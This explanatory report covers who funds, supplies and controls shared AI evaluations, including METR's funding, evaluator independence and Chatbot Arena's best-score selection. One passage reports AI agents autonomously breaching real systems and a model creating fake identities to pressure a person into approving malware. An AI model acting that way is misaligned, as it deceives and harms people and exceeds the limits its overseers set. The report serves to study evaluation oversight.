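# Who should govern shared AI evaluations and open safety research paid for by frontier labs and donors

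## What the shared goods are, who provides them and what capture means

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. An evaluation is a test, run before or after a model's release, that measures what an AI system can do (write working malware, for instance), how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold up against misuse. Labs run many evaluations themselves and leave others to evaluators, organizations that specialize in testing AI systems. Governments, customers and rival labs rely on the results, and on published research into making AI systems safe, usually without having paid for either.

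Much of the money comes from the labs and a few large donors, who have both the means to pay and an interest in doing so. But a company that pays for the test of its own product would like the product to pass, and a donor may own shares in that company or have firm views about which dangers deserve study. The governance question is whether shared tests and open research need rules or institutions to stop the funders from steering them, and which rules would do so without driving the funders away.

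### Public, club and common-pool goods

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others, as with a sandwich. It is excludable if the owner can keep people out, as with a cinema. Private goods have both properties and public goods have neither. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) defines a public good as something available to all that people can use without reducing its availability to others, and gives a stable climate as one example. Club goods, such as satellite networks and academic journals, are excludable but not rivalrous. Common-pool resources, such as fish in the open ocean, are rivalrous but hard to keep people away from.

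Blomquist and 15 colleagues, from institutions that include Oxford, Tsinghua University and the Carnegie Endowment, wrote more about relations between states than about who pays for a test. But their distinction between an end and the tools for reaching it applies here too. The end is safe and controllable AI, which benefits everyone, whoever paid for it. Funders pay for the tools, such as testing frameworks, standards and research budgets. Blomquist and colleagues point out that these may be rivalrous or excludable even where the end is a public good. Four of them are classified below on that basis.

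| Shared thing | Does one party's use leave less for others? | Can the owner keep outsiders out? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open testing software | No | Not once it is online | Public good |
| Published safety research | No | Not once it is in print | Public good |
| Held-out test set | Hardly, while it stays secret | Yes, and must | Club good |
| Grant program | Yes | Yes, though an open call for applications loosens this | Private good in the funder's hands, close to a common-pool resource once any qualified team may apply |

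The held-out test set differs from the other shared goods because publishing it destroys its value instead of turning it from a club good into a public one. It consists of questions that an evaluator keeps secret so that no lab can train a model on them. A model that has met the questions in training can score well from memory, which makes its score a poor measure of its ability. Even careful use reduces the set's value a little, because each new lab that runs the test might leak the questions. Labs and evaluators have begun to work on this problem. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot. Three Google DeepMind researchers write of it that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", and they expect that guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and for tests by government bodies. Whoever controls access to such a set still decides who gets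 a score.

A grant program converts a scarce private good into public ones. A dollar that goes to one research team can't go to another, so the money is rivalrous, but the papers it buys may be free to everyone. The person who picks the grants therefore picks which public goods get made. Computing power and specialist staff are also scarce, and Blomquist and colleagues class both, along with research funding, as rivalrous and excludable. Open testing software isn't used up when people use it, but it still depends on specialist staff with limited time to build and maintain it.

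### Why too little gets built, and why one lab may build it anyway

A lab that pays for safety work bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, with the rest going to competitors, customers and the public. Each lab also benefits if somebody else pays, so it has a reason to wait. Economists call this free riding, and Blomquist and colleagues expect it to keep investment in AI safety below what would be best for everyone together.

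In an invented example, five labs could all use a shared test of cyber capability, meaning how far an AI model can get in breaking into computer systems. The test costs $10 million a year for staff, servers and new tasks. It is worth $8 million a year to Lab A, $3 million to Lab B, $2 million each to Labs C and D, and $1 million to Lab E. The total is $16 million, so the test would leave the five labs $6 million a year better off as a group. But no lab would build it alone, because Lab A would spend $10 million to get $8 million in value, and the others would lose even more.

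A group gains from a shared good when the good's total value to its members exceeds its cost (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ > c). A member builds it alone only when its value to that member exceeds the cost (vᵢ > c). Public goods can therefore go unprovided when the group would gain but no single member values the good enough to build it alone.

Splitting the bill among the five labs can fail because each small lab has a reason to let the others pay. If each lab paid in proportion to what the test is worth to it, the rate would be 62.5 cents per dollar of value. Lab A would pay 5 million, Lab B 1.875 million, Labs C and D 1.25 million each and Lab E 625,000. Every lab would gain more than it paid. But if Lab E declines, the test is still worth 15 million to the other four, so they would do better to cover the missing share than to give up the test, and Lab E gets it free. Labs B, C and D can reason the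 same way. Even without Lab B, the largest of the four small labs, the test is worth 13 million to the rest. If all four decline, Lab A is left with a bill of 10 million for a test worth 8 million to it, and the test doesn't get made. The labs also have a reason to understate what the test is worth to them, because the stated value sets their share.

Now suppose the test becomes worth $12 million to Lab A, perhaps because its largest customers start asking for proof that its models have passed a cyber test. Lab A builds the test and has a net gain of $2 million. The other four labs pay nothing and together receive $8 million of value. In his 1965 book on collective action, the economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" when at least one member gains enough to supply the good whatever the others do. Blomquist and colleagues apply the idea to great powers, which might contribute to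 global AI safety while "establishing and enforcing standards that primarily serve their interests".

Everybody is better off with the test than without one, but Lab A now decides what it covers, when new tasks replace old ones, and who sees the scores. If Lab A's models are too willing to help with phishing, which means tricking people into handing over their passwords, Lab A can leave phishing out of the test. All five labs then report good scores, and an official who reads them can't tell that phishing was left out.

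The other labs are in a poor position to object. The test is worth 8 million to them in total, so a rival test costing 10 million wouldn't be worth it even if they cooperated perfectly. They could offer Lab A money in return for a say in the design, and it might agree, but it doesn't need their money. Paying for a good therefore tends to bring control of its content, especially where a second version isn't worth the cost to anyone else. Lab A could still sign the design away to someone else, but it has no particular reason to do so unasked.

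How much one generous payer can achieve depends on how contributions combine. Blomquist and colleagues separate three cases: aggregate efforts, where everyone's contributions add up; weakest-link goods, where the poorest contribution sets the level for all; and best-shot goods, where only the best contribution counts. Building a cyber test is mostly a best-shot good, since one excellent test serves five labs better than five mediocre ones would. Using it is closer to a weakest-link good, because Lab E can do damage by releasing a dangerous model without running the test, even if the other four labs run it. Lab A therefore has a selfish reason to give the test away, so free distribution is weak evidence that Lab A is disinterested.

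The Oxford paper lists several weaknesses in the public-goods view of AI safety. If safety is everyone's job, the few labs and states that create most of the risk may find it easier to escape blame. Companies might also invest less in safety research if others expect them to bear the costs and give away the results. And safety work often overlaps with work that makes models more capable, which is a reason to keep some of it closed. For example, a good collection of hacking tasks for measuring a model, as in the cyber test, is also good for training one. The free-rider problem remains, but these weaknesses are reasons not to assume that a shared good should always be open.

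One response to the shortage is to pool more money. A group of Chinese and Western AI scientists who met in Venice called AI safety a global public good and proposed independent international funds for safety and verification research, with money from states, philanthropists and corporations. Gardels reports in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* that they wanted the funds to grow to a third of AI research and development. That would address the shortage, but somebody would still have to decide what to spend the money on.

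### Who provides shared goods now

The providers in 2026 include labs, donors, research organizations and a government body. OpenAI has published a free guide to running outside tests, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), and hopes it will inform emerging standards. If it does, a company that evaluators test will have helped to define a good test. Longview Philanthropy, a donor, has had an AI program. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman counts it among the charities of effective altruism, a movement for evidence-based giving, and credits the movement's money with much of the evaluators' growth. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, unites twelve research organizations behind a common standard for outside evaluations. It is separate from the Frontier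 Model Forum, whose members are labs. The nonprofit METR made its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* public after the participating companies had given it access to internal models and approved which non-public facts it could disclose. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has searched for ways around OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, using prototypes and specially modified models that OpenAI supplied.

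In the last two cases, a lab can have influence without providing any funding, because the evaluator can't do the work without the lab's model. Whoever provides access may therefore have as much control over a shared evaluation as whoever funds it.

### How capture happens

Capture means that a funder or supplier steers what people study, find or publish toward its own interest. One form is capture by pressure, in which the funder offers a reward or threatens a loss to change a finding, such as a bonus for a clean report or a lawsuit over a bad one. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has a hundred-odd signatories, asks evaluators to refuse any payment contingent on their findings, and asks labs to protect evaluators from retaliatory litigation. Capture by pressure usually leaves a trace in a contract or an email, so a rule can forbid it explicitly.

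An evaluator that depends on a lab can be captured without any threat from the lab. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, invents an evaluator called Andy who is assessing his sister's AI company when she offers him a job at four times his salary. Nobody has asked him for anything, but Andy worries that he will lose the job and any future invitation to evaluate the company unless his report is glowing. Real incentives are less exaggerated, but some evaluators admit to them. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of labs' computing power "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies".

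Bak-Coleman shows that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, those charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all of them. He gives no case in which the incentives from these ties changed a finding, and he says his point is more about the structure and whether the public can trust it than about anyone's intentions. This claim is weaker than proven bias but still serious, because an evaluation that outsiders distrust is of little use to them even if it is correct.

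In capture by choice of agenda, the payer or supplier chooses the questions, though every reported result may be honest. Lab A and its missing phishing tasks are an example, and so is a donor who funds one line of safety research and ignores another. Limiting the evaluators' time can also narrow what gets tested. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, said OpenAI had agreed to five business days for a pre-release evaluation of its Astra model, although under the evaluators' own standard at least 20 are often necessary. SecureBio cut down its assessment, and NPR reports that it ended up with four days. OpenAI may simply have been in a hurry, but the effect on coverage is the same whatever the reason.

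Arguments about agenda are also hard to settle from outside, because a test that nobody ran, unlike a suppressed finding, leaves no draft that could leak. In early December 2026 Alex Meinke of Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's outside evaluators, complained that OpenAI was confining Apollo's assessment to one part of a model's training. OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access on offer and that Apollo could ask for more. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), neither man publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused.

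"Independent" is too loose a word for an evaluator because it can refer to funding or to judgment. Independence of funding means that the evaluator's income doesn't come from a party with a stake in the result. Independence of judgment means that the evaluator can choose its methods, reach its own conclusions and publish them without asking permission. An organization can have either one without the other. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, yet a note in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model says that OpenAI's communications and legal team required review and approval of the post (METR, 2026). OpenAI could therefore have changed the text, though the note doesn't show that it did. In the opposite case, a lab pays a fixed fee, whatever the findings, to an evaluator with full control of its report. The signatories of the Forum's letter would apparently accept that arrangement,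 provided the evaluator had no other significant business with the lab and could count on staying funded after unfavorable findings.

### Why the question became urgent in autumn 2026

These were matters for specialists until the summer of 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision) broke into real systems. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and by 11 August OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed autonomous hacks, as ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026) reported. The UK AI Security Institute found unauthorized real-world actions in 10 of 122 test runs in July, but no resulting harm. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* cautions that this figure isn't a failure rate for ordinary products, because the testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards.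 Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) includes Anthropic's disclosure in October that its model Mythos 5, during a test by the same institute, had created fake identities to press a person into approving malware.

The labs answered with promises of outside scrutiny. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's offer to let independent evaluators work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. Later that month executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". In November OpenAI named its first four embedded evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice but judged that the terms fell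 short of Altman's pledge.

The labs were writing those terms themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that they "have all the bargaining power". NPR found no law at the time that required a lab to submit to an outside evaluation. Illinois had passed one in July, according to MINT Research, but its audit requirement for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue doesn't start until 1 January 2028.

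## Tracing who pays for, supplies and controls a shared evaluation

A lab can influence a shared evaluation through access alone, so an evaluator's financial accounts don't show everyone who could steer it. To identify them all, a funder or official needs a list of everything the evaluation depends on and who could withdraw each item.

### How to map dependence

Five inputs cover most cases:

- Money: every grant, fee and donation, with its amount and end date. It is worth going one step further back than the name on the check, because a charity's wealth may consist partly of shares in a lab.
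- Model access: which models the evaluator can test, whether before or after release, and whether it sees only their answers or their internal workings too.
- Computing credits: free cloud time and free tokens, the small chunks of text by which labs meter and bill the use of a model. These belong on the map at list price, since otherwise they look like nothing.
- Staff: who used to work at a lab, who still holds shares in one, and who shares a home or an office with people who do.
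- Data: test questions, logs and incident records, and also the lab employees who can explain them.

Lab employees are an easily overlooked source of information for evaluators. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people, two of whom said publicly that they thought the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC quotes one of them, Mikita Balesni, as saying that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the dismissals, if an evaluator relies on candid conversations with a lab's staff, the lab can cut off that source.

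For each entry, the person drawing the map then asks who can withdraw it, with how much notice, and what work would stop. Whether the notice is long enough depends on how long it takes to find a replacement, so a donor who gives a year's warning does little harm if another donor turns up within six months. Money and access differ most in what work would stop, because one donor's money can replace another's but only OpenAI can supply an unreleased OpenAI model.

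Some of the answers should be in the evaluator's own reports. *Audit Cards* (2025) draws on a survey of 25 earlier works to propose a template for recording the auditor's identity, the scope, the methods, the resources and access, the integrity of the process and the arrangements for review in every report. Contracts are a better source where an official or funder can get them, because public documents leave gaps. METR's confidentiality policy, described in *How we protect confidential information* (2026), covers the nonprofit's funding and relationships with labs as well as model access, and sorts this information into six levels of secrecy. Such a policy is reasonable for an organization that handles trade secrets, but it means that an outsider should mark an empty cell on the map "unknown" rather than "none".

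### What 75 system cards show about funding

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, is the largest map of this kind so far. It covers 75 public system cards, the documents in which labs describe a model's tests and safeguards when they release it, and traces every evaluation in them to the organization that ran it and to that organization's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, the labs ran 68% (about 353) internally, and others ran the remaining 166 or so. The same outside evaluators recur across labs, and some of them take money from labs whose models they help to assess.

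Outside evaluators get their funding from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and that funding is significantly more concentrated than it would be if money had gone to evaluators at random. This suggests that many of these evaluators could close if a few funders lost interest, though it doesn't show that any funder distorted a result. There are few outside evaluators to begin with. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) names METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular as examples of specialized private evaluators, alongside a few government bodies.

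The researchers call their mapping preliminary, and it covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. Undisclosed funding could make the true concentration higher or lower. The system cards are also a limited source because labs write them. Leicht points out in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers can promote particular findings by choosing who gets access and what goes into the card. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), outside evaluations happen mainly when a company opts in or asks for them. So the 68% describes the testing that labs chose to report, which may differ from all the testing that took place.

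The internal share also depends on the subject. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined how 186 developer release reports and 248 outside sources covered matters such as bias, privacy and environmental costs. It found the developers' reporting sparse and often superficial. A count based on system cards will miss much of the outside work on subjects that developers neglect.

A simple percentage also counts a quick benchmark run the same as a three-week investigation. Even a complete funding map covers only one of the five inputs.

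### Who designs the test, and who controls what it runs on

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) set out a framework called PAAI, for power, access, adequacy and independence. Power is about who controls the evaluation. Access covers which evaluators are eligible to use models and computers, for how long, and with what right to renew. An arrangement is adequate if it allows rigorous tests suited to the setting where people will use the system. Evaluators are independent to the extent that they can choose what to test, run the tests, publish the results and continue through later model releases without anyone's approval.

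The most useful distinction is between design authority, which means deciding what to test and how to score it, and infrastructure authority, which means controlling the computers, data, funding and model access that the test needs. Design authority has two levels, since an evaluator may write the rules or may only contribute tasks under rules that somebody else wrote. If Lab A let the other labs add phishing tasks to the cyber test but kept control of the scoring, those labs would have only the lower level of design authority.

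Combining the two kinds of authority gives four arrangements, which call for different remedies.

| Arrangement | Who designs the test | Who controls what it runs on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Mostly others | Others | Hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans for a study that a Barcelona team designed and ran |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others | AfroBench, a test in 64 African languages that ran on Google and OpenAI credits |
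| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least in part | Sunbird AI's speech-recognition study in Uganda |
| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator runs the models | The EU AI Office in a joint test of AI agents |

Adan and colleagues applied the framework to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, selected from more than 200 candidate sources. African teams led the design of eight, two of which were reviews that ran no models. Of the other six, only Sunbird and the South African project SAfriSenti had full control of their infrastructure, and both reached the high level of independence. The other four reached only partial independence. Uhura is typical of these four. An African research community designed the benchmark and published freely, but it tested OpenAI's models on free OpenAI credits, several co-authors worked for OpenAI, and the company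 could have ended its access.

This pattern is partly true by definition, as Adan and colleagues admit, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The cases also show that controlling the design was never enough by itself to get a team past "partial". Better hardware would not always fix this. The Barcelona study ran on a single consumer graphics card, so a shortage of computers doesn't explain why the African hospitals had no part in the analysis.

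To check whether poverty explains the division of labor, Adan and colleagues recorded what each of the ten members of an international network of government AI safety institutes did in three joint tests, held in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. This gave 29 records because the United States skipped the third test. In every test, the institutes that led the work also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the 2025 test of AI agents, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and supplied the guides for judging the results. Income alone can't account for this division, because Canada, a rich country, like Kenya has no documented run of a model in any of the three tests. However, Canada may simply have preferred other work, and the published reports may leave out some of what participants did.

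The division may have made the scoring less accurate. In the agent test, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on which model did the scoring, and the disagreement tended to be worst for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India had no institute in the exercise, and Kenya had no control over the scoring, so the people best placed to notice a bad score in Kiswahili had little say over the scoring tool. The records don't prove that this caused the errors.

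The framework is weakest in how it treats grants. Adan and colleagues count a resource as the evaluator's own if the evaluator controls it for the funded period and the provider can't take it back at will, so a philanthropic grant counts fully and free cloud credits count only in part. Sunbird got the top rating after buying about 20 hours of high-end processor time with a Hewlett Foundation grant. Lelapa AI, a South African company that trained and tested a language model on free Microsoft credits, got a partial rating.

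Microsoft could have switched off the credits midway, whereas a foundation that has already sent the money has little influence over how the study ends. But Adan and colleagues define independence to include continuity, and they note that Sunbird's work depends on the renewal of its grant. A team hoping for next year's money may feel that dependence while writing this year's report. If Sunbird's infrastructure counted as only partly its own, the only project left in the top group would be SAfriSenti, which had no outside funding and used university computers, paid cloud services and volunteers. It would be better to rate each grant separately for its term and its renewal. The rule also gives the same rating to a foundation with no stake in the result and to one that owns shares in the company under test.

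Credits look worse than grants on the published terms. None of the access programs that the African teams used offers long-term access that renews automatically, and none of the commercial ones discloses its rules on what researchers may publish. IrokoBench, a test in 17 African languages, relied on five short-term sources of money and computing. Having five suppliers is safer than having one only if they can replace one another. If each supplies something that the others don't, losing any one of them could make the project fail.

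### METR's donors, tokens and access

METR is a good organization to try the procedure on because it publishes a fair amount about what it depends on but has still drawn sharp criticism.

METR's funding has grown quickly. In August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months, which CNBC compares with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* annualizes the new sum to $142 million, but that assumes pledges will continue at the same rate. The donors METR names include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, people from the trading firm Jane Street, the UK AI Security Institute and pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's. METR also receives a small amount from a contract with the European AI Office.

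The list has no amounts, so a reader can't work out what would stop if the largest donor left. By contrast, Epoch AI's *Funders* page gives the date and size of every donation of $70,000 or more to that research nonprofit, including $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic organization.

METR takes no funding from AI companies and, according to its *Featured Research* page, no compensation for its risk assessments. It also refuses donations made by frontier-lab employees or at their direction. Its earlier policy was less strict. METR's founder, Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that it was open to gifts from individual lab employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and the gifts stayed under half of its funding. Apollo Research, by contrast, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*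 (2025) that evaluators should get fair pay for their work, under a conflict-of-interest policy.

Labs give METR what it calls "significant free tokens", which it uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. If a lab stopped supplying them, METR could presumably buy tokens for that lab's public models, and with $71 million in new commitments it could probably afford a good many. The free tokens are a subsidy worth disclosing at list price, but they aren't a lab's strongest source of leverage over METR.

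Access to unreleased models and internal systems is much harder to replace. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* reproduces an early statement in which METR said that companies had given it some non-public access and computing credits, but that it didn't yet have formal arrangements or access commitments. By June 2026, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it had examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This was unusual. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most outside evaluators had never had access to a developer's live internal systems.

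In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions.

A month earlier, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke. The October terms only partly address this. They prevent Anthropic from vetoing the findings METR publishes while it is inside the company, but they don't guarantee that the evaluators can stay. Anthropic's own standard, set out in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. An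 embedded evaluator can't be fully independent operationally, because it works on the lab's machines. METR could survive a break with Anthropic as an organization, but it probably couldn't continue its assessment of Anthropic's internal systems.

Gyges also objects to METR's personal ties, citing METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as conflicted, and that by this standard METR would probably have to recuse itself. El Destape reported that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has also questioned METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic.

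The dispute over METR's donors is harder to settle. In a September 2026 post that drew nearly five million views, the Substack writer Kevin Bass claimed that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund Good Ventures Foundation and Coefficient Giving, and that these support METR. Protos, which reported the claim, said it had not checked whether it was true. Moskovitz replied that his Anthropic shares were entirely in his foundation and brought him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said the shares hadn't literally gone to his organization. METR's public list of donors includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, but it ends with "many others", so it doesn't rule out either as a donor.

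Moskovitz's reply addresses the worry about personal enrichment, but a foundation that owns part of Anthropic also has an interest in the company's value, because it has more to give away when that value rises. Forbes put the donated holding at up to 0.8% of the company, which would be worth more than $7 billion at the $965 billion valuation of May 2026. But the chain Bass describes is long, and an interest at one end puts pressure on METR only if someone along the chain can punish it for a harsh report. To show that, a critic would need to know how much of METR's budget comes from these sources and when the grants end, and METR's list includes neither.

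METR says it refuses the most direct kinds of payment, reduces other conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. In its conflict-of-interest policy, it asks staff to list every potential conflict on an assessment and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read the full list would have "materially less trust" in the result. Bak-Coleman applies this test to METR and other evaluators. He asks how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluator drew its staff from oil firms and its money from a charity that oil investors had funded. The comparison is fair with respect to public trust. But METR's test applies to one assessment at a time, and staff can use it more easily to spot an engineer whose partner works at the lab in question than to spot conflicts across a whole profession whose members know each other.

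### The cyber test on the map

In the invented example, a nonprofit evaluator now runs the cyber test for all five labs on the same $10 million a year. Lab A pays 60%, a foundation 30% and Lab B 10%. Labs C, D and E pay nothing. The evaluator spends $4 million running the existing tasks and $6 million on new ones.

| What the test runs on | Who can withdraw it | Notice | What would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
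| $6 million a year | Lab A | 90 days | All new tasks |
| $3 million a year | The foundation | End of a two-year grant | Half the new tasks |
| $1 million a year | Lab B | 90 days | A sixth of the new tasks |
| Access to the five models | Each lab, for its own model | None | All pre-release testing of that model |
| Free tokens, worth $500,000 per lab | Each lab, for its own model | None | A twelfth of the new tasks, if the evaluator has to buy the tokens |
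| Two engineers on loan, who own shares in Lab A | Lab A | 30 days | Server maintenance, until the evaluator hires replacements |
| Records of real break-ins | Lab C | None | Tasks modeled on recent attacks |

A common way to sum up the money is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how concentrated a market is. It adds the squares of the shares:

0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46

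A single payer would give 1, two equal payers 0.5 and ten equal payers 0.1. The test has three payers, but its funding is nearly as concentrated as if it had two equal ones. The evaluator can see from this that if it lost Lab A, the test would slowly go out of date.

But the index does not reflect who the payers are. If the foundation paid 60% and Lab A 30%, the index would still be 0.46, even though the labs' combined share would have fallen from 70% to 40%. The index can also fall when the labs' share rises. Counting the free tokens at list price brings the budget to $12.5 million, of which Lab A provides 52%, the foundation 24%, Lab B 12% and the remaining labs 4% each. The labs' combined share rises from 70% to 76%, but the index falls to 0.35, as if the evaluator had become less dependent.

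The index misses access altogether. Suppose Lab E trains a model that is very good at breaking into computers, and declines to let the evaluator test it before release. Lab E pays the evaluator nothing, so the evaluator keeps its money, staff and tasks, but it has no score for the model that officials most need to know about. It could buy access once the model is on sale, unless Lab E closed its account, but by then Lab E would already have decided to release the model. The foundation can't block the testing of any model, even though it gives the evaluation $3 million a year.

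Replacing all three payers with ten foundations that paid equal shares would lower the index to 0.1 but would not change Lab E's position. To change that, the evaluator would need a contract that commits Lab E to continued access, or a law that requires the test.

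## Judging whether funders bend evaluations and whether checks are needed

A map of dependence shows who could bend a shared evaluation, but we have to look at results to find out whether anyone has. Suppose that in the invented example Lab A's model completes 30% of the cyber tasks and Lab C's completes 45%. Lab A pays 60% of the evaluator's budget and Lab C pays nothing. The scores alone can't show whether the evaluator went easy on Lab A or Lab A's model is just worse at hacking.

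### Signs of capture

The most direct sign that funders bend evaluations would be results that differ by funder. The difference means little unless the evaluators test the same model, for example if two evaluators run the same tasks on it and Lab A pays only one of them. It also helps to know which result the funder wants, which is harder with AI than with most products. A lab presumably wants a high score in mathematics and a low one in hacking. But Leicht argues that alarming findings can also suit a developer, because a model that could do great damage sounds powerful, and that such findings win evaluators media attention. He adds that some donors fund both evaluators and policy groups that campaign for evaluations. A frightening report is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator has resisted its funders.

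A funder has privileged access if it sees the questions before its rivals do, can take the test more often, or receives data that they don't. Contracts and server logs record such access, so it is the easiest sign to prove, but one still has to show that the funder used it and that its score changed. To detect selective publication, an outsider needs a count of the tests that were run to compare with those reported. Missing topics are the hardest sign to interpret. An official might find that a test omits phishing even though it is common in records of real break-ins, but the reason may be that good phishing tasks are expensive to write.

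### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of privileged access is Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. It later became a company called LMArena, since renamed Arena. Visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry method, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents, much as chess ratings do. A model rated 50 points above another should win about 57% of the votes between them.

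*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that a provider could enter several unreleased versions of a model at once under anonymous labels, see their scores, and publish only the version it liked. Meta had 27 such versions on the site just before it released Llama 4 in spring 2025, plus 16 on a separate leaderboard for vision models. Google had 10. Because no academic lab had any, Singh and colleagues infer that the organizers had told only certain providers about the option.

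They also found that the site's data went mostly to large companies. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (those that anyone can download) shared 29.7%. Models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's contests, while those from Reka, a startup, never exceeded 3.3%. When Singh and colleagues increased the site's data from none to 70% of a model's training mix, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions similar to the site's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

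This is good evidence of privileged access and selective publication, but it doesn't establish how much Meta gained, because Singh and colleagues couldn't see the scores of the versions Meta discarded. They disclose that eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They first complained to the organizers in November 2024 because one of Cohere's models seemed to appear too rarely.

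LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes most of this. The company says that any provider could enter as many private versions as the site had room for, that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that Cohere itself had tested nine models before release in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. It also points out that a language model, not a human, grades ArenaHard, and says that open models had 40.9% of the leaderboard's contests, not the 8.8% it attributes to its critics. The last dispute is mostly about definitions. Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from open-weight ones (29.7%), which together make 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

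### What picking the best score is worth

Suppose a lab enters N equally good versions of a model, and each measured score is the true score plus random noise with a standard deviation (its typical size) of σ. If the lab publishes only the highest score, that score will on average be too high, because the luckiest version wins. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) puts the expected gain at roughly σ√(2 ln N), or 2.45σ for 20 versions. That formula is meant for very large N and overestimates the gain at the numbers labs actually use. For 20 versions with independent, normally distributed noise, the exact expected gain is about 1.87σ.

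| Versions entered | Approximation, σ√(2 ln N) | Exact expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.18σ | 0.56σ |
| 10 | 2.15σ | 1.54σ |
| 20 | 2.45σ | 1.87σ |
| 50 | 2.80σ | 2.25σ |

The size of the problem in points therefore depends on σ. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points from 10 versions and about 50 points from 20. These can't both hold for the same σ, since more versions should bring a larger gain. The first implies a σ of about 65 points and the second about 27. LMArena objects that its critics chose the variance themselves, which is a partly valid objection. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

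Singh and colleagues also ran a real experiment, entering one Cohere model twice under different labels without telling the organizers that the two were identical. The entries scored 1052 and 1069, with margins of error of around 21 points, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replies that the margins overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but picking the best score exploits that noise. If these are the usual 95% margins, the standard error σ is about 11 points, and the best of 20 identical entries would score about 20 points too high on average. More votes would reduce both σ and this gain.

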